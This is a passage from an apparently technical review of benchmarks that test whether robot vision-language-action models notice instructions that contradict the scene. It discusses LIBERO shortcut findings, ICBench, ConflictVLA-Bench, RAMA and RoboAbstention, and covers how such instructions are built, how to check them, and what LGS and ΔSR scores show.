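The results reverse on Object. Jiang and colleagues replaced the item in each instruction with every other item in the scene in turn. For example, "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" became "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two models that learn to predict video as well as actions, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA. The robot moved towards the original target in between 86.5% and 98.3% of trials and towards the newly named one in between 0.5% and 13.0%. The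 table gives the percentage of rollouts in which each model completed each task.

| Suite | Model | Reported by | Instructed task | Original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | OpenVLA-OFT | Xie and Alanwar | 97 | – |
| Goal | π0.5 | Xie and Alanwar | 97 | – |
| Object | OpenVLA-OFT | Xie and Alanwar | 0–1 | 97–100 |
| Object | π0.5 | Xie and Alanwar | 28 | 30 |
| Object | π0.5 | Jiang and colleagues | 11.5 | 69.5 |
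| Object | GR00T N1.7 | Jiang and colleagues | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| Object | Fast-WAM | Jiang and colleagues | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Object | LingBot-VA | Jiang and colleagues | 1.3 | 84.4 |

Different checkpoints can't be the whole explanation. Xie and Alanwar also tested a single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four suites, and it did the swapped task in 98% of episodes on Goal and 0% on Object. Whether the policy follows instructions depends on the scene, so a claim that it "ignores language" is incomplete without the name of the scene.

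The effect also appears outside simulation. In six real scenes with six objects each, Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 picked up the original target in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%. For GR00T N1.7 the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%.

A model can keep following the instruction even when the images make it redundant. Xie and Alanwar made the instruction redundant on Goal by painting a coloured square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. They then fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model on these images. The colour identified the task as reliably as the layout does on Object, but the model didn't learn to use it. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the model followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares.

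Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the base model's existing ability to process sentences, which let it fit the data using the instruction before it learned to use the square. The square's small size and the light fine-tuning may also have made the visual cue hard to learn. In either case, redundancy alone doesn't determine which cue a model will rely on. The difference between Goal and Object is well established, but its cause is less certain.

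The high scores on Goal also need careful interpretation, because the model only has to tell ten familiar sentences apart. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the object names in Goal instructions with random nouns such as "volcano" or "sandwich", the four models still completed the original task in 49.0% to 81.5% of rollouts. Success fell to between 4.0% and 12.0% when they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence.

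The words that weren't replaced probably explain the difference. "Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside" keeps "open the top" and "inside" when its nouns change, which is enough to distinguish it from the other nine. "Stove" wasn't on the list of words to replace, so "turn on the stove" would not have changed. OpenVLA-OFT also did the swapped task in 74% of episodes when Xie and Alanwar kept only the content words. The model may be treating the sentence as a label, as the much simpler networks of 2023 did.

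On Goal, the contradictory instruction "Put the wine bottle under the cabinet" is closer to the trained instruction for putting the bottle on top of the cabinet than to any of the other nine. A model that matches each instruction to the nearest trained one would put the bottle on top and fail the contradiction test, even though its choice depended entirely on the words.

### Two shortcuts

On Object, Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states and could identify with high accuracy which item the instruction named, even though the arm usually went to another. The information is present in the network, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. To study where the failure occurs, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLAs on five Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed, instead of whether the task succeeded. A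 first close on the requested object counts as a reach.

A robot model can learn two kinds of shortcut. With a scene shortcut, the arm goes where the task in that scene took it during training, whatever the instruction. With an instruction shortcut, the arm's movement does depend on the instruction, but it goes to where the named object was during training, even if the object is now somewhere else.

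Suppose a model learned to fetch ketchup from the left of the table in one scene and milk from the middle in another. In the test, it sees the ketchup scene, where milk stands on the right, and is told to pick up the milk. A model using a scene shortcut reaches left for the ketchup, one using an instruction shortcut reaches for the middle, and one that finds the milk in the image reaches right.

Moving the target without changing the instruction can't separate the two shortcuts, because both lead to the target's old place. When Zhang, Li and colleagues swapped the target with another object, five of the six models closed their grippers almost exclusively at the old place. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. Changing the instruction and leaving the scene as it was separates the shortcuts. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA followed the scene shortcut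 to the original task's location, while π0, π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to where the requested object had been in training.

The result for π0.5 doesn't fit well with that of Jiang and colleagues, who found that the arm headed for the original target in 86.5% of trials. The difference may depend on which objects the testers paired. If the ketchup now stands where the milk stood in training, a model using an instruction shortcut also moves to the ketchup and appears to be using a scene shortcut. Zhang, Li and colleagues used five pairs of scene and request, while Jiang and colleagues used every alternative in all ten scenes. This is a conjecture, and it wouldn't explain why π0.5 completed neither task in 42% of Xie and Alanwar's episodes. No single figure yet describes what π0.5 does on Object when the instruction is swapped.

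Zhang, Li and colleagues also traced how the instruction influences the arm's actions inside π0.5. In this kind of network, tokens take in information from other tokens through an operation called attention. The action tokens, which become the arm's movements, can get information from the instruction by two routes. In the grounding pathway, image tokens take in the object's name, and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens. In the direct pathway, the action tokens attend to the instruction directly.

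In the 200 episodes where the target had moved, they blocked one pathway at a time and left the images and the sentence unchanged. They counted reaches more strictly for this comparison, excluding cases in which the moved object stood at another task's training place. The unmodified model made 29 reaches by this count. Blocking the grounding pathway reduced that to zero, while blocking the direct pathway raised it to 64 and cut closes at the old training place by nearly half.

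π0.5 can locate the named object, and this affects its movements, but the direct pathway often overrides it by pulling the arm towards a remembered place. In the original scenes, the remembered place and the real one are the same, so nobody would notice the override, and π0.5 still reached its target in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked.

The explanation is incomplete, since most attempts still failed, with only 64 reaches out of 200. It is also specific to π0.5. In π0, neither block produced any reaches to the moved object. This fits another of their findings, that π0's attention from the object's name doesn't follow the object to its new position.

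The two shortcuts would produce different scores on a contradiction test. Suppose the instruction asks for milk in a scene that has none. A model with a scene shortcut fetches the ketchup, completes the original task and gets a bad score. A model with an instruction shortcut moves to where the milk used to stand and closes its gripper on whatever is there. Unless that object is the ketchup, the model fails the original task and appears to have detected the contradiction. On Object, a low success rate under a contradiction therefore isn't good evidence of understanding unless the tester also records where the gripper went.

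### Scenes built so that only the words decide

LIBERO's designers weren't trying to make language necessary. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMove*, built a benchmark around that requirement, which they call text-indispensability. If G is the set of goals that the robot could plausibly carry out in a scene, and g* is the intended one, every episode must satisfy

|G| ≥ 2, g* ∈ G, and only g* matches the instruction.

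The LIBERO-Goal scene also meets this condition, but its ten sentences are the same in training and testing. InstructMove tests models on layouts they haven't seen, and sometimes on new objects or new object categories, so matching the sentence to a memorised movement shouldn't be enough to succeed.

The tasks fall into four families. In the category tasks, the target stands among five objects of other kinds. In the attribute tasks, it stands beside two objects of the same kind that differ in colour, size, shape or material. The spatial tasks use two objects of the same kind and a third as a reference point, and the robot is told to pick the one behind or to the left of the reference point, as seen from the robot. The fourth family combines an ambiguous object with an ambiguous destination.

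A model that ignored the instruction and chose an object at random would be right in one in six category scenes, one in three attribute scenes and half of the spatial scenes. A reach rate of 50% would therefore be three times the chance rate in category scenes but no better than chance in spatial ones.

Tasks are scored by stage. For tasks that only involve picking something up, half the score is for coming close to the correct object and half is for lifting it. Tasks with a destination have four stages worth a quarter each. Reaching for a distractor indicates a problem understanding the instruction, while dropping the right object indicates a problem with control. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned four models on a hundred demonstrations per task. In the category and attribute tasks, GR00T N1.7 came second to π0.5 at reaching the correct object but rarely lifted it. If only completed tasks had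 counted, it would have looked as if the model hadn't understood the instructions.

Scenes of this kind would also suit contradictory instructions, with one change to the scoring. Suppose a table holds a red, a blue and a green mug, and the instruction specifies a yellow one. The scene has no usual target, so a model that grabs a mug at random picks the one from the base task only a third of the time. Its success rate on ICBench's measure would be low, and it would be wrongly scored as resisting the contradiction. The tester would have to count any completed pick as a failure, as Jang and colleagues do on Goal when they check all ten goal predicates after an instruction that names no feasible task.

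## Writing instructions that cannot be carried out, and checking that they cannot

After choosing the scene, a tester has to write an instruction that can't be carried out in it, and this can go wrong in two ways. The instruction may turn out to be an odd but accurate description of the original task, so a robot that completes the task gets a bad score for doing the right thing. Or it may ask for something else that the robot could do, which makes it a counterfactual instruction like those of Fang and colleagues. A robot that holds still then gets credit for not following an instruction it could have carried out.

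### ICBench's four edits

To build ICBench, Zhang and colleagues use four types of edit:

| Edit | What changes | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | An attribute of the object to be moved | "pick up the black bowl" → "pick up the white bowl" | Does the description of the object matter? |
| V2 | An attribute of the destination | "place it on the plate" → "place it on the black plate" | Does the description of the destination matter? |
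| V3 | Both attributes | "put black bowl on the plate" → "put white bowl on black plate" | Does a larger mismatch matter more? |
| V4 | The spatial relation | "put the block on the table" → "put the block under the table" | Does the relation between object and destination matter? |

V1 to V3 describe the objects wrongly but still require the same movement. V4 requires a different movement, because following "under" would mean aiming the arm somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the attribute edits as a test of shallow grounding and the spatial edit as a test of deeper grounding.

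V2 is a weaker contradiction than V1. V1 replaces "black", which was true of the bowl, with a false word. V2 keeps every word of the original instruction in the same order and adds a colour for the plate, whose colour the original didn't mention, so a model that relies on familiar words still has all the ones it needs.

Zhang and colleagues state three design principles. An edit should change as few words as possible, so that the instruction stays natural and close to those in training. Every edited instruction must be incompatible with the scene. The edits should range from simple attribute mismatches to impossible spatial relations.

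Small edits have a clear advantage because unfamiliar wording can lower success by itself. If the only change is from "black" to "white", a drop in success has few other possible explanations.

The guarantee is harder to assess because Zhang and colleagues describe no procedure for checking the instructions. Four edits to each of their thirty tasks would make 120 instructions, but the paper prints only five edited phrases, most of them shortened, and does not link to code or data. A web search found no public list of the rest.

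### ConflictVLA-Bench's definition and families

Hou and colleagues define a conflict formally. A task consists of an instruction x, a scene E and an initial state s₀, which give three sets of conditions:

- P(x): what the instruction presupposes and demands
- W(E, s₀): the relevant facts about the scene at the start
- C(E): the limits set by physics and by what the objects can be used for

The task is in conflict when no feasible execution from s₀ satisfies every condition in

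P(x) ∪ W(E, s₀) ∪ C(E).

For example, a robot is told to take the bowl on the stove and put it on the plate, but the stove is empty. P(x) requires a bowl to be on the stove at the start and on the plate at the end. W(E, s₀) includes the fact that nothing is on the stove at the start, so no execution can satisfy both sets. If P(x) only required the bowl to be on the stove at some point, the robot could put it there and then move it to the plate. Hou and colleagues rule this out by attaching a time to each condition.

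The definition is exact once someone has written down the three sets, but P(x) has to be derived from an English sentence. The definition doesn't determine whether "the white bowl" requires a white bowl or only helps the listener find the bowl that is there.

Hou and colleagues sort conflicts into four families:

- In an instruction-internal conflict, the sentence makes incompatible demands, so the contradiction is clear without looking at the scene.
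- In an object-grounding conflict, the sentence names an object or destination that isn't there.
- In a spatial-relation conflict, everything named is present, but the sentence assumes an arrangement that is false at the start.
- In a physical-feasibility conflict, everything named is present, but the requested action is impossible with those objects.

These families don't match ICBench's edits. V1 to V3 would mostly be object-grounding conflicts, because the scene contains no white bowl or black plate. V4 would be a physical-feasibility conflict, although Zhang and colleagues call it spatial. "Under the cabinet" describes where the bottle should end up, and Hou and colleagues reserve their spatial family for relations that have to hold before the robot starts. The two benchmarks' "spatial" results are therefore not comparable.

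Each family also has four levels, which depend on the number of manipulation steps and the number of things wrong. The examples in this table are constructed for illustration, for a scene with a cabinet but no teapot or piano:

| | One conflict | Several conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| One step | L1: "put the teapot on the cabinet" | L2: "put the teapot on the piano" |
| Several steps | L3: "open the top drawer and put the teapot inside" | L4: "open the piano and put the teapot inside" |

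Hou and colleagues warn that the levels describe how an instruction is built, not how hard it is. L3 also raises a scoring problem that single-step instructions avoid, because the robot can open the drawer as asked and might be right to do so to look for the teapot. If it then stops, it has handled the instruction sensibly, although a tester who expects it to hold still would disagree.

### From task file to 1,413 cases

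Hou and colleagues generate their instructions from LIBERO's task files in five steps:

1. They parse the original instruction, the goal predicate and the scene.
2. They extract the objects, the goal conditions and the relevant spatial and physical constraints.
3. They choose an editing operation for the family and level they want, and apply it without changing the scene.
4. They link each conflict to the original feasible task and prepare two versions of the prompt. One contains only the instruction. The other begins by asking the model to check the task's premises and hold back if they conflict.
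5. They run automatic checks and then inspect the cases by hand.

The manual inspection has two stages. Inspectors first check that, in every case, the conflict is real and observable, its family and level are correct, and the original task is still valid. They then recheck all flagged cases, along with a sample from every family and level. They correct labelling errors where they can, and remove a case if, for example, the supposedly missing object is in the scene after all.

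This leaves 1,413 cases, or 2,826 with both prompts. The cases come from forty original tasks, with about 35 conflicting versions of each. Hou and colleagues don't report how many cases they removed, how many people inspected them or how often the inspectors agreed. But they describe checking every instruction, and they require the conflict to be observable, which ICBench's principles don't mention.

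If a model acts on a self-contradictory instruction, poor perception can't be the cause, because the contradiction is entirely in the sentence. Physically impossible instructions avoid the dispute over charitable readings, and multi-step tasks show whether one bad part of an instruction affects how the model handles the rest.

This approach gives testers less control over the wording. To contradict the instruction "put the bowl on the plate", a tester might add "without moving the bowl". If success then falls, the cause could be the contradiction or the four extra words. Hou and colleagues compare each rollout under a contradictory instruction with a rollout of the original task from the same starting arrangement. This comparison controls for whether the model can do the task, but not for odd wording, because the original instruction is also shorter and more familiar.

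A better control would be a feasible twin, an instruction with nearly the same words that the robot can carry out. For "put the bowl on the plate without moving the bowl", the twin could be "put the bowl on the plate without moving the stove". Both are equally long and equally unusual, but only the first is contradictory. If a model fails as often with the twin, its failures on the contradiction are weak evidence that it understood the instruction.

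### RAMA: swapping words by program

Song and colleagues built a much larger set for RAMA, because they also wanted to train a model to reject instructions. They took the language annotations in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm works at a desk, and sorted the defects into six kinds:

| Defect | What is wrong | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Names a colour, texture or surface that isn't there | 1,452 | 20 |
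| Physical | Names a shape or size that isn't there | 1,302 | 18 |
| Semantic | Names an object that isn't there | 1,205 | 40 |
| Motion | Asks for a movement the arm can't make | 756 | 26 |
| Safety | Asks for something dangerous | 1,085 | 25 |
| Out of context | Unrelated, illogical or nonsensical | 1,140 | 30 |
| Mixed | Several words replaced at once | 7,313 | – |

A program created the visual, physical, semantic and motion defects by identifying what was in the CALVIN environment and replacing an adjective, noun or verb in an existing instruction. Song and colleagues then added synonymous wordings and the mixed cases, which make up just over half the total. They used GPT-4o to write the safety and out-of-context instructions.

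Swapping words with a program takes little effort and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. It works well in CALVIN, which has four versions of one desk, so a short list covers everything that could be there. But if a word such as "orange" appears only in defective instructions, a model can learn to reject any sentence containing it, regardless of the scene. To prevent this, a tester could use words that fit some scenes but not others. LIBERO makes this easy for objects, because some Object scenes contain ketchup and the Goal scene doesn't.

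Some of RAMA's defects also don't suit a contradiction test. A dangerous instruction should be rejected whether or not its words match the scene. Movements beyond the arm's reach are impossible, but the images may not make this obvious. In one test on a real robot, Song and colleagues asked the robot to put a watermelon in a yellow bowl when the watermelon was too far away. Someone who saw only the picture might think the request was reasonable.

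### Language models as authors, and fixed rules instead

A language model can also write the instruction from a picture of the scene. In *End-to-End Listen, Look, Speak and Act*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed Gemini 2.5 Pro an image of a LIBERO scene, told it which kind of defect to use, and asked for a command the arm couldn't execute and a reply explaining why. The four kinds of defect were visual, semantic, motion and out-of-context, similar to those in RAMA. The test set has one command of each kind for each of the forty tasks, 160 in total.

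Using Gemini to write the commands produces more varied sentences than swapping words, and lets each command fit what is in the picture. But the same model also determines whether a command is impossible, and Wang and colleagues describe no separate check. If Gemini misses a small object and writes a command to fetch it, a robot that correctly fetches the object fails the test.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboAbstention, a benchmark for models that take a picture as input and describe in words what a robot should do. It uses 250 images from each of five robotics datasets and generates the instructions in three phases.

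In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 4.6 describes the image in a fixed format. For each object it lists the colour, material, shape, texture, approximate size, location and state, such as open or closed. It also notes whether a robot could move the object and whether it weighs more than about ten kilograms. Finally, it suggests some objects that are clearly absent and would be surprising in that scene.

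In the second phase, a program applies fixed rules to this description. If an object's size class is larger than a container's, for example, the object won't fit. The third phase fills in one of 171 sentence templates with objects that meet the relevant condition. Yeke and colleagues then keep at most one instruction per category for each image, which leaves 6,069:

| Category | Example | Number | Impossible? |
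|---|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | "Give me the rubber duck" (no duck) | 1,250 | Yes, unless it is hidden |
| Ambiguous referent | "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table" (several blocks) | 420 | No, but the robot should ask which |
| Underspecified intent | "Move that over there" (no gesture or context) | 1,246 | No, but the robot should ask what and where |
| Subjective intent | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 | No, but the robot doesn't know the answer |
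| Physical infeasibility | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 50 | Yes |
| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 1,067 | Yes, for a robot that can't smell |
| Contradictory | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 837 | Usually |
| False premise | "Turn off the monitor" (already off) | 957 | No, there is nothing left to do |

Only missing referents, physical infeasibility and contradictory instructions are close to what a contradiction benchmark for VLAs needs. Together they make up 2,137 instructions, or 35% of the total. In the other categories, a good planner should ask a question or point out that the task is done, but the instruction doesn't conflict with the scene in a way that rules out every action.

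Physically impossible instructions are hard to generate automatically. The size rule produced only 50 from 1,250 images, and none from one of the five datasets. Instructions that name a missing object are much easier to generate, because almost all objects are absent from any given image.

"Give me the red wooden block without touching it" is not necessarily contradictory, because a robot could push the block with another object. Yeke and colleagues sorted the cases in which GPT-5.4 failed to abstain. In 137 of them, the model tried to get around a ban on contact by using a tool or some other indirect method. They count these cases as failures. Some of the plans may have been unreasonable, but sliding the block across the table with a ruler would satisfy the instruction.

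Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the first phase carry through to the final labels. If Claude misses a second red bowl, the rules will treat the first one as unique. An object chosen because it is missing could also be present but out of sight. The prompt favours objects that a robot could easily carry, which are also the ones most likely to be inside a closed drawer. It reduces the risk by asking for things that would be out of place, such as a rubber duck, but an image can't rule out that one is hidden.

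A tester working in LIBERO can avoid much of this, because the simulator has an exact list of the objects and their positions. The second-phase rules could run on that list instead of a description by Claude. But the list is less useful for colours. A task file may call an object "black_bowl", but a name such as "plate" doesn't include the colour, so someone has to look at the image before adding a colour.

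### One task, edited eight ways

LIBERO-Goal trains a model to "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet" and, in the same scene, to "put the wine bottle on the rack". The instructions below are illustrations and don't come from either benchmark. They assume that the bottle starts on the table, the stove is empty and the scene contains no piano. The last column gives the number of words a tester would have to add, remove or replace to reach the nearest instruction the model was trained on.

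| Type | Constructed instruction | Truly impossible? | Can the cameras show it? | Nearest trained instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | "put the white wine bottle on top of the cabinet" | Doubtful | Only partly | The original, 1 word |
| V2 | "put the wine bottle on top of the green cabinet" | Yes, if the colour is a requirement | Yes | The original, 1 word |
| V3 | "put the white wine bottle on top of the green cabinet" | Yes, because of the cabinet | Yes | The original, 2 words |
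| V4 | "put the wine bottle under the cabinet" | Yes, if the cabinet is fixed and has no gap beneath it | If its lower edge is in view | The rack, 2 words |
| Instruction-internal | "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet without moving the bottle" | Yes | No need to look | The original, 4 words |
| Object-grounding | "put the wine bottle on the piano" | Yes | Yes | The rack, 1 word |
| Spatial-relation | "put the wine bottle that is on the stove on top of the cabinet" | Only on a strict reading | If the stove is in view | The original, 5 words |
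| Physical-feasibility | "put the cabinet inside the wine bottle" | Yes | Yes | None is close |

The V1 instruction fails as a test because "white wine bottle" can mean a bottle of white wine, so a robot that puts the bottle on the cabinet may have understood the sentence correctly. "Red" has the same problem. "Blue" avoids it because blue wine is rare, but the tester has to check that the bottle doesn't have a blue label.

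The self-contradictory instruction repeats "the bottle" at the end, which sounds clumsy but avoids an ambiguity. If the instruction ended with the more natural "without moving it", "it" could refer to the cabinet, and the robot could carry out the whole instruction by putting the bottle on top and leaving the cabinet where it was.

A piano works better as the missing object than a teapot, because a teapot could be hidden in a closed drawer. A tester who replaces the bottle instead of the destination should also choose something too large to be hidden.

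The spatial-relation instruction is a conflict under Hou and colleagues' definition, because the wine bottle isn't on the stove at the start. But it is the only wine bottle in the scene, so a robot that moves it anyway may just be acting on the instruction's most likely meaning.

The last column matters because a model may treat an instruction as a label and match it to the closest instruction from training. "Put the wine bottle on the piano" differs by one word from the instruction for the rack and by three from the original. A model that put the bottle on the rack would fail the original task, so it would appear to have detected that there was no piano.

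Even "Put the wine bottle under the cabinet" won't necessarily make the robot do the original task. It is closest in meaning to the original instruction, which names the same two objects, but closer in wording to the rack instruction, which is two word changes away instead of three. A tester can't know which kind of similarity affects the model, and should record which task the robot did.

The table also shows a conflict between two of ICBench's principles. The edits that change the fewest words are the easiest to read charitably as feasible requests, while the most clearly impossible request, to put a cabinet inside a bottle, is unlike anything in the training data. "Without moving the bottle" is a reasonable compromise because it is impossible on any sensible reading and has a feasible counterpart of the same length, "without moving the stove".

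### How far ICBench's guarantee holds

In ICBench's own example of V1, the instruction names a white bowl but the only bowls are black, which contradicts the scene if the colour is a requirement. The definition is difficult to apply to many other tasks because V1 is supposed to replace an attribute of the object, and "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" has no attribute to replace. The same is true of the wine bottle instructions in the Goal suite. Zhang and colleagues still report V1 results for all three suites, so they must have added a word to these instructions or edited them in some other way.

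Adding a colour to an instruction may not make it false when the object is packaged food. "The red ketchup" is true, and "the blue milk" is false of the milk but could be true of the carton. The tester can avoid this problem by choosing a colour that appears nowhere on the object, its label or its contents, but has to look at the rendered image to find one. Without a list of ICBench's instructions, nobody else can tell whether the colours were checked this way.

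None of the four edits applies to "Turn on the stove". The instruction has no object to move and no destination, and "on" is part of the verb instead of a spatial relation. Yet ICBench's thirty tasks include all ten in the Goal suite, and the paper doesn't explain how this one was handled.

V4 can also produce instructions that the robot could follow. In the Spatial suite, the robot puts a bowl on a plate, and the obvious edit is "under the plate". The robot could do this by setting the plate on top of the bowl. In the Object suite, "under the basket" might be possible if the arm can lift the basket, while "beside the basket" is easy. Even the printed example of a block under a table is possible if the arm can reach the floor there.

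These two types of mistake affect the results differently. If a V4 instruction is feasible, a robot that completes the original task has still done the wrong thing, because the bowl is on the plate instead of under it. The success rate is still good evidence that the robot didn't follow the instruction, and only the claim that it should have held still is wrong.

An added colour that happens to be true is a more serious mistake, because the robot is then right to complete the original task. One such mistake in a suite of ten tasks could raise the success rate of a model that followed instructions perfectly by up to ten percentage points. ICBench's success rates under contradiction are all above 76%, so at least eight of the ten edits would have to be wrong to fully account for any of them.

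This seems very unlikely for V4. It is harder to dismiss for V1 in the Object suite, where the same doubt about labels and contents could apply to every task. ICBench's claim that its instructions are guaranteed to be impossible therefore isn't well supported. Its main result doesn't depend on every instruction being impossible, but conclusions drawn from small differences between the four edits do, because a single ambiguous instruction could produce those differences.

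### Checks before the robot moves

A program with access to the task file and the simulator can check the following:

- Every object that is supposed to be missing is absent from the task file, including from closed drawers.
- Any relation that the instruction assumes is false in every starting arrangement. Objects can shift by a few centimetres between arrangements, so "the bottle to the left of the bowl" may be false in one and true in another.
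- The edited instruction doesn't describe another object in the scene. This matters most in the Spatial suite, where changing the position of one black bowl may describe the other.
- The requested result isn't already true at the start, as it would be if the robot were told to put the ketchup outside the basket.
- The edited instruction doesn't match any trained instruction exactly. The program should also record the closest ones.
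- The words that make an instruction impossible also appear in feasible instructions for other scenes.
- Each contradiction has a feasible twin of similar length and wording.

People are better at finding unexpected readings and checking what the images show. Their part of the work could go like this:

- At least two people see only the model's camera images and the instruction, and decide independently whether the robot could carry it out. The set should include feasible twins, so that answering "impossible" every time doesn't work.
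- They write down why an instruction is impossible. If two people give different reasons, it may contain an unintended conflict.
- They look for pronouns with two possible meanings, phrases such as "white wine bottle", and colours that could describe a label.
- For impossible placements, someone steers the simulated arm and tries to do what the instruction asks. This would quickly show whether the basket can be lifted or the bottle fits in the drawer.
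- The tester removes or rewrites any instruction on which people disagree, and reports how many there were.
- The tester publishes every instruction with its original, its twin and the reason it can't be carried out.

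## Scoring by whether the original task gets done

The simplest way to score a contradiction test is to reuse LIBERO's goal predicates. The tester runs the model with the original instruction and again with the contradictory one, then compares how often it completes the original task. ICBench and ConflictVLA-Bench both do this. The method needs no new software, and nobody has to watch the rollouts, but a drop in the completion rate is easy to misread, whether it is large or small.

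### The Linguistic Grounding Score

Zhang and colleagues call their measure the Linguistic Grounding Score (LGS). If ℓ is the original instruction, ℓ̃ is the contradictory one, and SR is the percentage of rollouts that complete the original task, then

LGS = SR(ℓ) − SR(ℓ̃)

On the Goal suite, π0 completed the original task in 95.8% of rollouts with the normal instruction and in 76.4% when the instruction contained a false spatial relation. Its LGS is 95.8 − 76.4 = 19.4, which is 97 fewer successes in 500 rollouts. On the Spatial suite, π0.5 completed the original task in 97.4% of rollouts with the normal instruction and in 97.6% with the same type of edit. Its LGS is −0.2, or one extra success.

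A model that ignores the instruction has an LGS of about zero. A perfectly grounded model never completes the original task under a contradiction, so its LGS equals its normal success rate. The highest possible score therefore depends on skill. A model that succeeds in 60% of normal rollouts can't score above 60, and one that can't do the task at all scores zero, about the same as a skilled model that ignores the instruction. This matters for weaker models, but hardly at all in ICBench, where all the normal success rates are above 95%.

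### ICBench's results

The table gives the success rate under each contradiction (in per cent), with the LGS in brackets.

| Suite | Edit | π0 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | V1, object's attribute | 90.4 (6.4) | 96.2 (1.2) | 97.8 (−0.2) |
| Spatial | V2, destination's attribute | 96.2 (0.6) | 97.8 (−0.4) | 96.4 (1.2) |
| Spatial | V3, both attributes | 89.8 (7.0) | 96.4 (1.0) | 96.2 (1.4) |
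| Spatial | V4, spatial preposition | 92.4 (4.4) | 97.6 (−0.2) | 92.4 (5.2) |
| Object | V1 | 93.8 (5.0) | 96.2 (2.2) | 97.8 (0.6) |
| Object | V2 | 90.2 (8.6) | 90.4 (8.0) | 96.2 (2.2) |
| Object | V3 | 98.2 (0.6) | 96.4 (2.0) | 99.8 (−1.4) |
| Object | V4 | 91.6 (7.2) | 88.2 (10.2) | 99.6 (−1.2) |
| Goal | V1 | 90.2 (5.6) | 93.8 (3.8) | 97.8 (0.2) |
| Goal | V2 | 84.4 (11.4) | 90.4 (7.2) | 98.2 (−0.2) |
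| Goal | V3 | 88.2 (7.6) | 94.2 (3.4) | 98.4 (−0.4) |
| Goal | V4 | 76.4 (19.4) | 93.6 (4.0) | 90.2 (7.8) |

In 31 of the 36 combinations, the model still completed the original task at least 90% of the time. The average LGS is 7.0 for π0, 3.5 for π0.5 and 1.3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

The spatial edit has the largest average effect, at 6.3 points, but much of that comes from π0 on Goal. The average is 2.8 points for V1, 4.3 for V2 and 2.4 for V3. The low figure for V3 is odd, because two false colours should disrupt the models at least as much as one if the models responded to the meaning of the colours. Yet on both Object and Goal, all three models completed the original task more often when two attributes were false than when only the destination's was. For π0 on Object, the difference was 40 rollouts out of 500.

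This makes it unlikely that the drops under V2 came from a model detecting that the destination was wrong. The particular phrases may have disturbed the arm's movements instead, but nobody can check this without the unpublished instructions.

### ConflictVLA-Bench's measures and results

Hou and colleagues report four outcome measures for their matched pairs of valid and contradictory rollouts:

- The premise-consistent success rate (PCSR) is the share of pairs in which the valid rollout completes the task.
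- The reference goal success rate (RGSR) is the share in which the contradictory rollout completes that same task.
- ΔSR is PCSR − RGSR, the same subtraction as in LGS.
- The failure rate (FR) covers only the pairs whose valid rollout succeeded, and is the share of those in which the contradictory rollout failed.

The results for all eight models (ΔSR in points, the rest in per cent) are:

| Model | PCSR | RGSR | ΔSR | FR |
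|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7 | 22.5 | 56.2 | 76.7 |
| π0-FAST | 83.4 | 44.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 |
| π0 | 93.1 | 57.6 | 35.5 | 41.6 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0 | 69.1 | 29.9 | 30.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1 | 63.2 | 29.0 | 34.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3 | 71.1 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| UniVLA | 84.1 | 59.5 | 24.6 | 34.5 |
| π0.5 | 94.5 | 77.2 | 17.3 | 23.0 |

All eight models completed the original task less often when given contradictory instructions, with drops ranging from 17.3 points for π0.5 to 56.2 for OpenVLA. Seven of them still completed it in more than 40% of the contradictory rollouts.

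Random failures raise FR but tend to cancel out in ΔSR. π0.5 succeeded with the valid instruction in 94.5% of pairs and failed with the contradictory one in 23.0% of those, or 21.7% of all pairs. Its overall success rate fell by only 17.3 points, so in about 4.4% of pairs it must have failed with the valid instruction and succeeded with the contradictory one. ΔSR subtracts these reversals from the failures, while FR leaves them out. A model that was unaffected by the instruction and failed at random in a fifth of its rollouts would have a ΔSR of about zero but an FR of about 20%. Part of the FR for OpenVLA and π0-FAST, which often fail valid tasks, may therefore have nothing to do with the contradiction.

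The subtraction in ΔSR also keeps a general drop in performance from being mistaken for better handling of contradictory instructions. With the premise-checking prompt, RGSR fell by 5.4 points for OpenVLA and 20.8 for π0-FAST, which would look like an improvement on its own, but PCSR fell by more, 20.2 and 38.8 points. Both models completed the original task less often under valid and contradictory instructions alike, and the gap between the two narrowed.

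The size of the drop also depends on the type of conflict. This table gives ΔSR for each family:

| Model | Self-contradiction | Missing object | False spatial relation | Physically impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 49.2 | 49.8 | 61.6 | 64.5 |
| π0-FAST | 41.2 | 32.1 | 15.5 | 64.8 |
| π0 | 17.6 | 26.0 | 55.9 | 43.1 |
| VLA-JEPA | 16.5 | 22.8 | 42.1 | 43.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 45.4 | 44.2 |
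| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0 | 19.0 | 47.0 | 29.5 |
| UniVLA | 14.5 | 19.5 | 31.2 | 33.0 |
| π0.5 | 1.2 | 19.8 | 10.6 | 37.3 |
| Average | 20.6 | 25.5 | 38.7 | 45.0 |

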